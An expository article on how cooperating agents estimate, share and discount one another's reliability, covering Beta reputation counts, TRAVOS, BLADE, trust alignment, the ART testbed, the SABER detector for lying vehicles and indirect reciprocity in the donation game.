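# How cooperating AI agents infer, share and weigh estimates of one another's dispositions

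## What a disposition estimate is and how agents share one

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps. It takes in information, acts, and uses the result to choose its next action. A multi-agent system is a set of agents acting in a shared environment, either for one owner or for owners whose interests conflict. For decades, most of these agents were purpose-built programs that negotiated prices, traded network bandwidth or played simulated soccer. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a newer kind that combines a large general-purpose model, usually a language model, with tools and with channels to users and other systems.

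A disposition is a fairly stable tendency in an agent's behaviour, such as how often it succeeds at a task, keeps its commitments or cooperates when it would gain more by cheating. An estimate is one agent's judgement of the disposition of another agent, called the target. It may be a number, a probability distribution or a few lines of text. A report is an estimate, or an account of some experience with the target, that one agent (the reporter) passes to another. The trust weight is how strongly the receiver lets that report change its own estimate or decision. A reputation is an estimate that pools many reporters' experience and is available to other agents.

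### Dispositions, intentions and abilities

The belief–desire–intention model, a classic design for agents, separates what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. All three can change within minutes. A delivery agent that learns a road is closed has a new belief, and if it then gives up on arriving by noon, it has a new intention. Neither change is much help in predicting next week's deliveries, but a record of nine on-time deliveries in ten is some help because it is evidence of a disposition. An honest agent can state its intentions when asked, whereas a disposition shows only over repeated occasions.

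Dispositions include both ability and willingness, and an agent can have one without the other. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that relying on another agent requires believing that it can do the task, intends to do it, will persist, and will have the opportunity. They multiply the strengths of these beliefs to get a degree of trust. If opportunity is certain, a coder with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.6 scores 0.54, as does a coder with ability 0.6 and willingness 0.9. The score alone doesn't show that the first coder needs a better incentive and the second needs training or an easier task.

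Castelfranchi and Falcone were arguing against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that "trust" in commerce was only a warm word for a calculated probability. They concede that he would be right if trust contained nothing else. But they reply that the probability comes from beliefs about competence, character and circumstances, and that anyone who wants to change it has to know which of these is low. This seems right for diagnosis, but it is a weaker objection to using a single number for a single choice, such as which of two coders gets the next job. Multiplying these factors also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that gives up sooner on tasks it finds hard.

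(The vocabulary varies. Castelfranchi and Falcone keep "disposition" for the willingness side, and some early work uses the word for the truster's own leaning towards optimism or pessimism.)

### Why a team needs estimates

The most obvious use of these estimates is assigning work. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a reliability memory for teams of language models, describes how current systems use estimates of competence to select one model for a query or to combine the answers of several. Choosing partners matters more in open systems, where agents belong to different owners and come and go. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) points out that no agent in such a system can have full information about its partners' abilities, strategies and interests. A seller can deliver shoddy goods, leave with the money and return under a new name.

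An agent also uses its estimate of a partner to decide how much of the partner's work to check. Suppose that reviewing the work takes 1 unit of effort and an error that slips through wastes 10. If review catches every error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in ten, so an agent should review a partner that succeeds 75% of the time but not one that succeeds 95%. Calibrated trust means relying on a partner as much as the evidence and the consequences of error justify. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that too much confidence leads an agent to delegate to incompetent partners and leave them unsupervised. Too little leads it to pass over good partners, waste time on controls and write instructions so detailed that the partner's own knowledge goes unused. They would also have the agent stop collecting evidence once the effort of getting the next piece outweighs its value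 to the decision.

### Origins

Early designers of multi-agent systems mostly avoided the problem by assuming that every agent was trustworthy. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, objected that this assumption works in a laboratory but fails wherever some agents are malicious. The thesis gave the first formal account of trust that a program could run. It represents trust as a number from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1, with zero covering strangers. Marsh excludes +1 because it would mean blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence.

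Marsh distinguishes an agent's basic readiness to trust anyone from its general trust in a particular agent and its situational trust in that agent to do a particular job. Someone may trust their brother to drive them to the airport but not to fly the plane. Situational trust is the product of the job's utility, its importance and an estimate of general trust, and the trusting agent cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold. The estimate comes from remembered dealings in similar situations. An optimist takes the highest remembered value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean. With remembered values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the optimist's estimate would be 0.8, the pessimist's 0.2 and the realist's 0.5.

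The formula has flaws, some of which Marsh points out. For example, multiplying negative utility by negative trust gives a positive result. The bigger problem for sharing is that the product combines how the target behaves with what the truster has at stake, so an agent with different stakes could make little use of it.

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace research on agents that model other agents to "fictitious play", a 1951 method in which each player of a game forecasts the other's moves from the frequencies of its past moves. The standard approach in chess was to plan against a perfect opponent, but researchers in the 1990s found that a game-playing program could do better by learning a particular opponent's weaknesses. A disposition estimate is a model as Albrecht and Stone define it, a function that takes some of the interaction history and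 returns a prediction of the next action, a goal or a class of behaviour such as "aggressive".

These ideas have been slow to reach language-model agents. Dignum and Dignum complain that most current systems treat every interaction as stateless and keep no lasting record of how others performed. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a paper on negotiation among language models, mentions one exception, RepuNet, in which agents maintain reputations of their peers.

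### One estimate from observation to update

Suppose a planner on a software team has given a coder ten bug fixes. Eight passed their tests and two failed. These outcomes are the planner's direct evidence, meaning what it has itself observed of the target, here the coder. The evidence is incomplete because a passing test shows little about whether the code is easy to maintain.

The planner then infers a tendency from the outcomes. It could use the overall success rate, or a separate rate for each combination of bug type, programming language and deadline. Albrecht and Stone point out that ignoring a relevant factor makes predictions worse, but including too many makes learning too slow because the number of combinations multiplies. If each of the three factors has four values, the planner has 64 rates to learn from ten observations. Language models can at least infer a peer's overall reliability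 from a written history. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most of the models tested identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Then comes compression. The planner keeps a tally, or writes a profile (a short structured text or set of ratings that another agent can read), and lets the ten transcripts go. Some of what disappears matters:

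- Dates. Two early failures followed by eight successes suggest a coder that has improved. Eight successes followed by two failures suggest one that has just broken. The tally is eight and two either way.
- Tasks. If both failures were database fixes, the coder may be excellent at everything else and useless for the database job that comes next.
- Who saw what. Once "succeeds about 75% of the time" has passed through several agents, a receiver cannot tell whether three reports rest on thirty observations or on the same ten.

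A shared estimate can even omit the criterion of success. In an example from Ramchurn and colleagues, one customer calls a travel agent good because the prices are low, and another because the seats are good.

Now a release manager joins the team and asks about the coder. The planner sends its report, either directly or through a central store like those online marketplaces run. The release manager must give the report a trust weight. It may take the report at face value or discount it, usually by moving it towards "nothing is known", in case the planner is mistaken or dishonest. It then acts, for example by assigning the coder a fix and reviewing the result, and updates its estimate based on the outcome.

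How an agent acts on an estimate also determines what evidence it gets next. If the release manager reads the report as a warning and never assigns the coder anything, it will never discover that the report was wrong. An agent whose estimate is too high tends to discover the error, because it keeps using the target and seeing failures.

### The Beta count

A simple way to carry out the inference is to count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed the method for online markets, and many later systems use it or something close to it. Suppose the target succeeds at each task with some fixed but unknown probability p. Before any evidence, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely; statisticians call this a flat prior. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution over p, a curve whose height is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f.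 Its mean is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The extra terms add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A stranger therefore starts at 0.5, and a single success raises the estimate to 0.67, whereas the raw success rate would be 100%. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give an estimate of 0.8.

The width of the curve matters as much as its mean. Here are the coder's record and one ten times as long with the same raw success rate:

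| | 8 successes in 10 | 80 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Range holding 95% of the probability | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Mean after one more failure | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The means are close, but the longer record gives a much more certain estimate. The ten-task record is compatible with a coder that fails half the time and with one that almost never fails. If a job requires a success rate of at least 0.7, the coder is about 98% likely to meet that standard given the long record and about 69% likely given the short one. This is a reason to share both counts and not just the mean, since a mean of 0.75 could come from eight successes in ten tasks or from two in two.

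Reports in this form are easy to combine because the counts add. If another agent saw five successes and one failure, the pooled record is thirteen successes and three failures, with a mean of 0.78. The addition is valid only if the two agents observed different events, so Jøsang and Ismail rule out counting the same evidence more than once. If the second report only repeats the planner's, double counting gives sixteen successes and four failures. The mean rises slightly to 0.77, and the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.09, although nobody has observed anything new.

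The method also assumes that p stays constant, that tasks are interchangeable and that someone has scored each outcome correctly. Jøsang and Ismail relax some of these assumptions. Their system can count a half-satisfactory outcome as half a success and half a failure, give valuable transactions more weight than trivial ones, reduce the weight of feedback as it ages, and give less weight to reporters of low standing. It still loses the details of the tasks.

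### Five ways an estimate can fail

Each of the steps from observation to action can go wrong, and the resulting failures fall roughly into five kinds.

- A stale estimate was accurate when the agent formed it but no longer fits the target. The coder's owner swaps its language model for a cheaper one, and the record of 80 in 100 stays on file.
- A biased estimate leans in one direction because of how the evidence came in. Ramchurn and colleagues note that when unhappy buyers leave no rating, a seller's total on eBay comes out too high.
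- Accumulated error builds up as reports pass from agent to agent. The planner mistakes a network fault for a refusal to work and tells two colleagues, and the release manager then hears from three agents that the coder is uncooperative.
- Manipulation is deliberate. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805; two of them had built good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. A single party can do the same with Sybil identities, many accounts that look like independent agents.
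- Misplaced trust is reliance that the evidence does not justify, and it can occur even when the estimate is correct. The release manager accepts the coder's legal advice because its bug fixes are good, or drops its own right answer because its colleagues disagree, as language-model agents did under peer pressure in experiments that *Σ-Mem* cites.

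## The TRAVOS model and discounting a stranger's report

Jøsang and Ismail's Beta system gives a report more weight when the reporter has a good reputation. Klos and La Poutré (2004), in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, chose not to do this, because an agent can be good at its job and a poor judge of others. The agents in their simulations were cooperative and truthful, so each agent added the others' counts at full weight. Agents with rival owners can't safely do the same, since a reporter may praise its partners and disparage its competitors.

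*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) proposed scoring reporters on their reports. The model was designed for self-interested agents from different organisations that team up to share computing resources. It became a standard point of comparison for later trust models, including several in this section.

### How TRAVOS weighs a report

In TRAVOS, an agent starts with the Beta count of its own dealings with the target, and asks reporters only if those dealings leave it unsure. It measures its confidence as the share of the Beta curve that lies within a chosen margin of the mean. Suppose a release manager has seen a coder succeed twice and fail twice. The mean is 0.5, but only 37% of the curve lies within 0.1 of it, so a manager that wants, say, 80% confidence at that margin will ask other agents. An agent with a long record of its own won't, because messages use resources and the harm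 from a misleading report could outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

Reporters send counts of successes and failures. The receiver can safely add these counts together, as the Beta system does with separate observations, only if reporters tell the truth and define success as the receiver does, and if the target treats everyone alike. TRAVOS is for cases where reporters lie or the target treats some agents better than others.

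The receiver keeps a history for each reporter, pairing each past report with what happened when the receiver later dealt with that target. When a new report comes in, TRAVOS computes its mean and finds which of five equal bins between 0 and 1 contains it. It then counts the successes and failures that followed the same reporter's earlier reports in that bin. TRAVOS uses bins because identical reports are too rare to build a record on. The counts give a second Beta curve, which describes how often targets turn out well after similar reports from this reporter. The probability that the new report is accurate, written ρ, is the share of the area under this second curve that lies inside the bin.

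The next step weakens the report. The flat prior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. TRAVOS moves the report's mean and standard deviation towards those values:

adjusted mean E = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted standard deviation σ = 0.289 + ρ × (reported standard deviation − 0.289)

Only one Beta curve has this mean and spread. Taking away the flat prior's imaginary success and failure leaves the counts that the receiver adds to its own:

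adjusted successes = E²(1 − E)/σ² − E − 1

adjusted failures = E(1 − E)²/σ² − (1 − E) − 1

Both adjustments are necessary. Without the first, an agent with no other information would take a known liar's figure as its own estimate. The second deals with reporters that exaggerate how much they have seen. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a Beta curve with parameters 540 and 280, whose mean is 0.66. If a reporter contributes 5,000 and 5,000, simply adding these to the parameters lowers the mean to 0.51.

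### A claim of 18 successes and 2 failures

Suppose a reporter tells the release manager that the coder has succeeded 18 times and failed twice. The reported mean is 0.86, which falls in the top bin, and the standard deviation is 0.07. How much the release manager discounts the report depends on how targets performed after the same reporter's earlier reports of 0.8 or more. The last column adds the release manager's own two successes and two failures.

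| Outcomes after similar reports | ρ | Adjusted successes | Adjusted failures | New estimate of the coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (report taken at face value) | 1 | 18 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 19 successes in 20 | 0.94 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| none yet | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 14 successes in 20 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

TRAVOS starts a stranger at an estimated accuracy of 0.2, because a flat curve has a fifth of its area in each of the five bins. At that accuracy, the twenty outcomes the stranger claims count as about one. The reporter with the poor record would gain very little by exaggerating. If it claimed 1,800 successes and 200 failures, TRAVOS would still treat the report as less than one observation. The same report from the reporter with the good record would count as about 200 observations.

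The last row also shows a weakness in TRAVOS. Targets that this reporter praises succeed about 70% of the time, so its praise is useful evidence. An agent that relied on that record alone would estimate the coder's chance of success at 15/22, or 0.68, before counting its own experience. TRAVOS instead calculates the probability that the reporter's figure was right to within a bin and, because that probability is low, discards nearly all of the report.

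### Simulated liars and the majority filter

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 reporters and 101 service providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Accurate reporters passed on their counts unchanged, noisy ones added random error, and liars inverted the estimate, so that 0.9 became 0.1. In the main comparison, the consumer had never dealt with the providers, so it relied on reports alone. Always guessing 0.5 in this market gives an average error of about 0.25.

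The rival method, by Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska, extends the Beta reputation system. It assumes that most reporters are accurate and ignores any report that deviates strongly from the average. This majority filter needs no history, so it works on the first day, but it keeps no record of which reporters to avoid.

When some or all of the reporters lied, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the filter, and its error fell as the consumer gained experience with each reporter. Both methods beat a constant guess of 0.5 when half the reporters lied but did worse than it when all of them lied, though TRAVOS had the smaller error. The filter was more accurate only when every reporter was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Its lead was small but statistically significant, and probably arose because the noise averaged out to zero, so removing the outliers left a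 good estimate.

Reports could also hurt an agent that had evidence of its own. When half the reporters lied and there were only ten past dealings with each, combining reports with direct experience was for a while less accurate than using direct experience alone. This did not happen with twenty dealings.

The filter's assumption is hard to defend when a seller is new to the market. Teacy and colleagues point out that if nobody has dealt with the seller yet, the only agents that will offer an opinion on it are those with a reason to lie. TRAVOS can discount all of their reports. Its weakness is that it assumes behaviour stays constant, so a reporter that earns a good record and then starts lying keeps its influence until enough bad outcomes accumulate.

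### Reports that are wrong in a predictable way

Liars who always reverse the truth are very informative, because anyone who knows their habit can reverse their reports to recover it. TRAVOS can at best ignore these liars. Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, proposed BLADE, a model that learns how to interpret each reporter's reports.

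BLADE describes a seller by features that matter to the buyer, such as whether deliveries are on time. For each reporter, it learns the probability of each rating given each feature. In the worked example, a buyer has received nine of ten deliveries from one seller on time. A reporter gives this seller nine ratings of "unsatisfied" and one of "satisfied", so the buyer learns that this reporter tends to rate punctual deliveries "unsatisfied". The reporter then gives an unknown seller nine ratings of "satisfied" and one of "unsatisfied", and the buyer concludes that this seller is usually late. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the reporter is lying or cares about something else, such as packaging, that happens to coincide with slow delivery.

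Bayes' rule determines how much weight BLADE gives each rating. If a reporter says "satisfied" after 90% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones, each "satisfied" multiplies the odds of lateness by nine. At 70% and 30%, the factor is 2.3. A random reporter, at 50% and 50%, has a factor of one and so doesn't change the estimate, which means BLADE needs no separate filter for such reporters.

Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with TRAVOS and the majority filter. A buyer first dealt with 11 known sellers, then judged 11 unknown ones from the reports of 20 reporters. As the share of deceptive reporters rose from zero to 100%, the other two methods' errors grew and BLADE's did not change. The test favoured BLADE because every deceiver reported the opposite of what it saw. When the reporters were noisy instead, BLADE did about as well as the others.

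BLADE adapts to change by shrinking all its old counts by a constant factor after each observation. When the simulated sellers changed their behaviour halfway through a run, this version recovered much faster than one without forgetting, but its estimates were less steady before the change. Collusion is a harder problem because a reporter can describe every seller consistently except the one it is paid to promote, and BLADE will interpret that false report in the same way as the others. Regan and colleagues answer that one colluder has little effect when there are many reporters, but this relies on an honest majority, which TRAVOS was meant to do without.

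Haghpanah and desJardins (2012) object in *PRep* that BLADE works well only when reporters are extremely honest or extremely dishonest. Their own model assumes that a biased reporter changes a fixed share of bad outcomes into good ones, or the reverse. An agent estimates that share by comparing the reporter's claims with its own direct experience, then uses it to correct the reports. If an optimist reports 40% of failures as successes and claims 14 successes in 20, the true number is about (14 − 0.4 × 20)/(1 − 0.4) = 10. In a test with ten direct interactions per target, the average error was 0.043, against 0.078 for TRAVOS. With 30 direct interactions the two were equal, so the correction helps most when an agent has little evidence of its own. The method also needs reports on varied targets, because an optimist describing a target that never fails has no failures to hide and looks honest.

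### Trust alignment

Honest reporters may also disagree because they apply different standards. *Trust Alignment and Adaptation* (Koster, 2012) treats this as a translation problem. Two agents first exchange evaluations and factual descriptions of interactions they have both observed. The receiver uses these to train a decision tree that converts the other agent's rating into the rating the receiver would have given. The conversion can depend on the facts of the interaction, for example if the other agent judges an academic article's first author more harshly than its co-authors.

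Koster tested alignment with five agents, each of which used a different formula to judge authors by their articles. There were 50 authors and 1,000 articles, and each agent saw the work of only 40% of the authors, so it had to ask others about the rest. Nobody lied in the first experiment, but a filter designed to catch deceivers still rejected most of the messages and did little better than no communication. A much cruder method, which adds the average difference between the two agents' past ratings, did better than the filter. The full alignment method was the most accurate.

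Unaligned advice was sometimes worse than none, depending on what an agent assumed about authors it had no information on. If it gave them a neutral rating of zero, any communication helped, but if it used the average of its own past ratings, unaligned advice from agents with different standards made its estimates less accurate. An agent with a sensible default may therefore do well to ignore even honest colleagues whose standards it hasn't learned.

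Alignment needs a lot of shared experience. In the comparison, it outperformed a simpler method, which used one correction for each possible rating, only from around 100 shared articles. In Koster's pairwise tests on a rating scale from −5 to 5, one difficult pair of agents needed 200 shared interactions before the mean squared error fell below 1. With only ten shared interactions, alignment was better on average than no alignment but occasionally learned a harmful translation. Agents must also be willing to describe each interaction, which may take considerable resources or reveal private information.

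In a later experiment, Koster replaced honest agents with liars that gave random ratings. The full method performed almost as well as before, because the liars still described the articles truthfully and the receiver could predict its own rating from the description. If the liars had falsified the descriptions too, the method would have lost this advantage, and filtering would have been the better choice.

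### Paying for estimates in the ART testbed

All of these tests used markets designed by the inventors of the methods. The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed was meant to be neutral. In its competitions, agents appraised paintings for clients, and more accurate appraisers attracted more clients in the next round. Each agent knew some periods of art better than others. It could pay for its own research, buy opinions on a painting from rivals, or buy information about those rivals' reputations. The opinions and the reputation information could both be false. The agent with the most money at the end won.

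*The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, describes IAM, the agent that won the 2006 competition, which had 17 entries. IAM beat the runner-up in the final by about 28%. It combined opinions by weighting each in inverse proportion to its error variance. If IAM's own variance was 1 and a rival's was 4, it would give its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and the rival's 0.2. The combined variance would be 0.8, so even a rival that much less accurate could reduce IAM's error.

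To estimate the variances, IAM kept a table of 100 possible combinations of expertise and spending for each rival. After each round, it compared the rival's opinion with the painting's true value and updated the table by Bayes' rule. It also allowed for the chance that the rival had changed its spending. IAM used a separate statistical test to reject rivals whose errors were too large even for the least accurate honest appraiser.

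Lecture slides by Sukthankar give a rule for buying opinions for an agent of this kind. The agent always uses its own opinion, drops likely cheats and goes through the remaining rivals in order of estimated variance. It stops when another opinion would reduce the combined variance by less than 15%. If all appraisers were equally good, the first purchase would cut the variance by 50%, the fifth by 17% and the sixth by 14%, so the agent would buy five.

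So buying opinions on paintings could be profitable, up to a point, but the case for buying reputations is much weaker. IAM's formula for judging a rival used the rival's own past opinions and the paintings' true values, not third-party reports. IAM had little need for those reports because the game revealed the true values after every round. The agent in Sukthankar's slides also sent random reputation values to rivals it suspected of cheating, so some of the reputations on sale were deliberately worthless. However, IAM's win wasn't a controlled experiment, and its margin may have been due as much to careful spending as to its trust model.

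### Trust that confirms itself

Many agents never learn the true value of the painting, or learn it too late, so they have to judge a reporter partly by whether its report is believable. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that follows Bayes' rule but is unsure whether its source works as described. In this model, a surprising message changes what the agent believes about the world and also lowers its trust in the source. For example, when a colleague emails asking for money, the request is so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam.

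Suppose the release manager is 80% sure that a coder is reliable, and gives a reporter a 50% chance of being well informed. A well-informed reporter is right 90% of the time, and any other reporter is guessing. If the report is favourable, the chance that the reporter is well informed rises to 60%. If it is unfavourable, that chance falls to 34%, and the release manager's confidence in the coder falls to 63%. If the release manager had been certain that the reporter was well informed, its confidence in the coder would have fallen to 31%.

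In both cases, the reporter has gained or lost trust only by agreeing or disagreeing with what the release manager already thought, before any outcome has tested the reporter. This is self-confirming trust, and Noor and Yang show that it leads to a form of confirmation bias. Each step is reasonable given the starting belief, but if that belief is wrong, honest reporters lose influence because their accurate reports contradict it.

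TRAVOS avoids part of this problem because it changes a reporter's score only after an outcome. But an agent that never deals with the targets a reporter warns it about collects no outcomes for that reporter's low ratings, so ρ for those ratings stays at 0.2. The agent then keeps giving the reporter's warnings the same weight, whether or not they are accurate.

### One lie among many true reports

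In collaborative perception, vehicles share what their sensors detect so that each can see around obstacles. A car often has to act before it can check whether a reported oncoming vehicle is really there. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a compromised vehicle that hides or invents one object and reports everything else correctly. If each vehicle has a single trust score, the compromised one can easily keep a high score. With a flat prior, 100 correct reports and ten false ones give a score of 0.90. If the ten false reports all concern the same oncoming car, a separate score for reports about that car is 1/12, or 0.08.

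Their estimator, SABER, keeps the general score but adds a second stage. A running total rises whenever a vehicle omits an object it should be able to see, or reports one that nothing else supports, and falls when its reports are normal. If the total passes a threshold, SABER opens a separate Beta state for that pair of vehicle and object. The vehicle's overall trust then cannot exceed its lowest pair score, so correct reports about other objects can't make up for the lie.

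SABER updates a pair using a reference q, the probability that the object exists according to the other vehicles. The vehicle's consistency is q if it reports the object and 1 − q if it omits it. This evidence is weighted in proportion to |2q − 1|. When q is 0.9, an omission has a consistency of 0.1 and a large weight. When q is 0.5, the report has no weight because the other vehicles give no indication of whether the object exists.

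The reference excludes reports from the vehicle being assessed. Otherwise, an attacker that invents a car would supply much of the evidence that the car exists, and its report would look consistent with a reference based largely on its own claims. SABER also excludes the vehicle's reports from the histories that determine how reliable the other witnesses are, so that the vehicle can't discredit a witness by contradicting it and so weaken the evidence against itself.

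Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from a simulated driving dataset, each with three to five vehicles, one of them compromised. The table gives results for attacks on a single object when vehicles share lists of detected objects. "Caught" is the share of attackers flagged at the end of a ten-frame attack, and "false alarms" is the share of honest vehicles flagged. MATE is an earlier Bayesian method that pools evidence across objects.

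| | Hidden object: caught | False alarms | Invented object: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 100% | 5.6% |
| SABER with one pooled state per vehicle | 69.4% | 2.0% | 75.0% | 5.3% |
| SABER with the reporter in its own reference | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |

MATE detected slightly more attackers that hid an object, but it produced four times as many false alarms and missed most attackers that invented an object. Quadrupling its penalties raised detection of invented objects to only 35.6%, with false alarms at 32%.

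Including a reporter's own reports in the reference used to judge it lowered performance far more than pooling the objects did. Part of that drop comes from using the same cut-off for scores on different scales. But when Liu and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each version so that it caught at least 90% of attackers, both weakened versions still raised more false alarms than the full one.

SABER did less well when vehicles shared processed sensor features instead of lists of objects. Against one such attack, it caught only 49% of the vehicles that tried to hide an object, partly because the attack often failed. Another defence, LUCIA, did better than SABER against an attack that disturbed the whole feature map. Attacks that last only one or two frames may end before SABER reacts, and an attacker that keeps switching objects spreads the evidence over many pairs.

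TRAVOS checks a reporter against later outcomes, whereas SABER checks it against other reporters, so SABER shares some of the majority filter's dependence on those others being honest. SABER's tests included only one attacker. Two compromised vehicles could confirm each other's false reports, and leaving each vehicle out of the reference it is checked against would not prevent this. Even with a single attacker, SABER may be unable to tell which vehicle is lying if only one honest vehicle can see the disputed spot and its record is similar to the attacker's.

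## The donation game and the spread of errors among private opinions

TRAVOS and SABER work because reports can be checked against what happened, such as whether a delivery arrived on time or a reported car was there. Conduct is harder to score, because whether an agent was wrong to refuse help depends partly on who needed it. Each judgement therefore rests on an earlier judgement of someone else, and honest agents that follow the same rule and watch the same events can end up with opposite opinions of one another.

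Evolutionary game theorists study this problem with the donation game. In each round, two agents chosen at random from a population act as donor and recipient. The donor can cooperate, giving the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or defect by doing nothing. If c is 1 and b is 5, two agents that each help the other once both end up 4 ahead, but a donor always saves 1 by defecting. Agents that meet repeatedly can repay each other directly. Indirect reciprocity can work even among agents that never meet again. They help those who have helped others, so a donor that gives up 1 now can expect help from third parties later.

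In most of these models, one agent's entire estimate of another is a single word, "good" or "bad".

### Image scoring and the leading eight

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple rule called image scoring. A donor's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and agents help only recipients whose score is above a threshold. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) explains the usual objection that refusing a free rider lowers the refuser's own score, so an agent that wants help later has no reason to refuse anyone. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* adds that image scoring is vulnerable to errors and to agents that always defect.

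A better rule has to separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, so it must consider the recipient's reputation and perhaps the donor's as well. In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules of this kind. Each rule has an assessment part, for rating donors, and an action part, for deciding whom to help. With two actions and two possible reputations for each party, there are 2⁸ ways to assess and 2⁴ ways to act, or 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that eight of these, now called the leading eight, sustain full cooperation and keep out free riders. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives the stable rules mathematically for public reputations, and the leading eight are among them.

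All eight rate a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one. They differ over bad recipients. One of them, Stern Judging, rates donors like this:

| | Recipient is good | Recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | good | bad |
| Donor refuses | bad | good |

An agent using Stern Judging helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Simple Standing, another of the eight, differs only in that helping a bad recipient also earns a good rating.

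Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public, so everyone always has the same opinion of a given agent. If an observer misreads an action and spreads the wrong verdict, the whole population shares the mistake.

### One misperception among three agents

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar all use Stern Judging, see every interaction and start out rating one another good. Each keeps its own opinions. Cedar helps Birch, but Ash misreads this as a refusal, and nobody makes another mistake.

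| What happens | Ash's conclusion | Birch's and Cedar's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar helps Birch | Cedar refused a good agent, so Cedar is bad | Cedar is good |
| Ash refuses Cedar | Ash refused a bad agent, so Ash is good | Ash refused a good agent, so Ash is bad |
| Birch refuses Ash | Birch refused a good agent, so Birch is bad | Birch refused a bad agent, so Birch is good |

Ash now rates both of the others bad, and they both rate Ash bad. The split is permanent, even though all three have followed the rule exactly. When Birch helps Cedar, Ash sees an agent helping a bad recipient, which confirms its opinion of Birch. Cedar rates Birch good, so Ash's refusal to help Birch confirms Cedar's opinion of Ash.

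If Cedar had helped Birch again before Ash had to make a decision, Ash would have gone back to rating Cedar good. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, considered a population of N agents in which one agent wrongly rates another bad and no further errors occur. They calculated that under Stern Judging, the population returns to full agreement with probability 1 − 1/N. For Ash, Birch and Cedar, that probability is 2/3.

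Larger populations nearly always recover from a single error, but slowly. Under Stern Judging, the expected recovery time is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) − N interactions, or about 175 for 50 agents. If each observer misreads one action in twenty, those 50 agents will make several hundred new errors in that time. Under Simple Standing, recovery is certain and its expected time grows only in proportion to N, because an agent with a bad rating can repair it by helping anyone.

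### The leading eight with private opinions

Hilbe and colleagues then simulated the game with recurring errors. Their main experiment had 50 agents. The donor and the recipient always observed the donor's action, and each other agent observed it with probability 0.9. Every observer had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse, independently of the others. The agents never compared opinions. Hilbe and colleagues calculated average payoffs from long runs of the game, with b = 5 and c = 1.

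On a slower timescale, the agents could change their rules. An agent would pick another at random, and the more the other agent earned, the more likely the first was to copy its rule. Very rarely, an agent would try a random rule. Each of the leading eight competed with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a separate experiment. The table shows how much of the time each rule and unconditional defection prevailed, and the calculated chance that 50 agents recover from a single disagreement.

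| Rule | Rule in use | Unconditional defection | Recovery from one disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | 65.8% | 100% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | 89.1% | 10.6% | 100% |
| L3, Simple Standing | 0.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| L6, Stern Judging | 0.0% | 100.0% | 98% |
| L7, Staying | 24.4% | 70.1% | over 99.9% |
| L8, Judging | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98% |

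The 50% for Judging is misleading, because agents using it came to rate everyone bad and never helped. Only L1, Consistent Standing and Staying produced any cooperation. Even when every agent used Consistent Standing and saw every interaction, the cooperation rate fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%.

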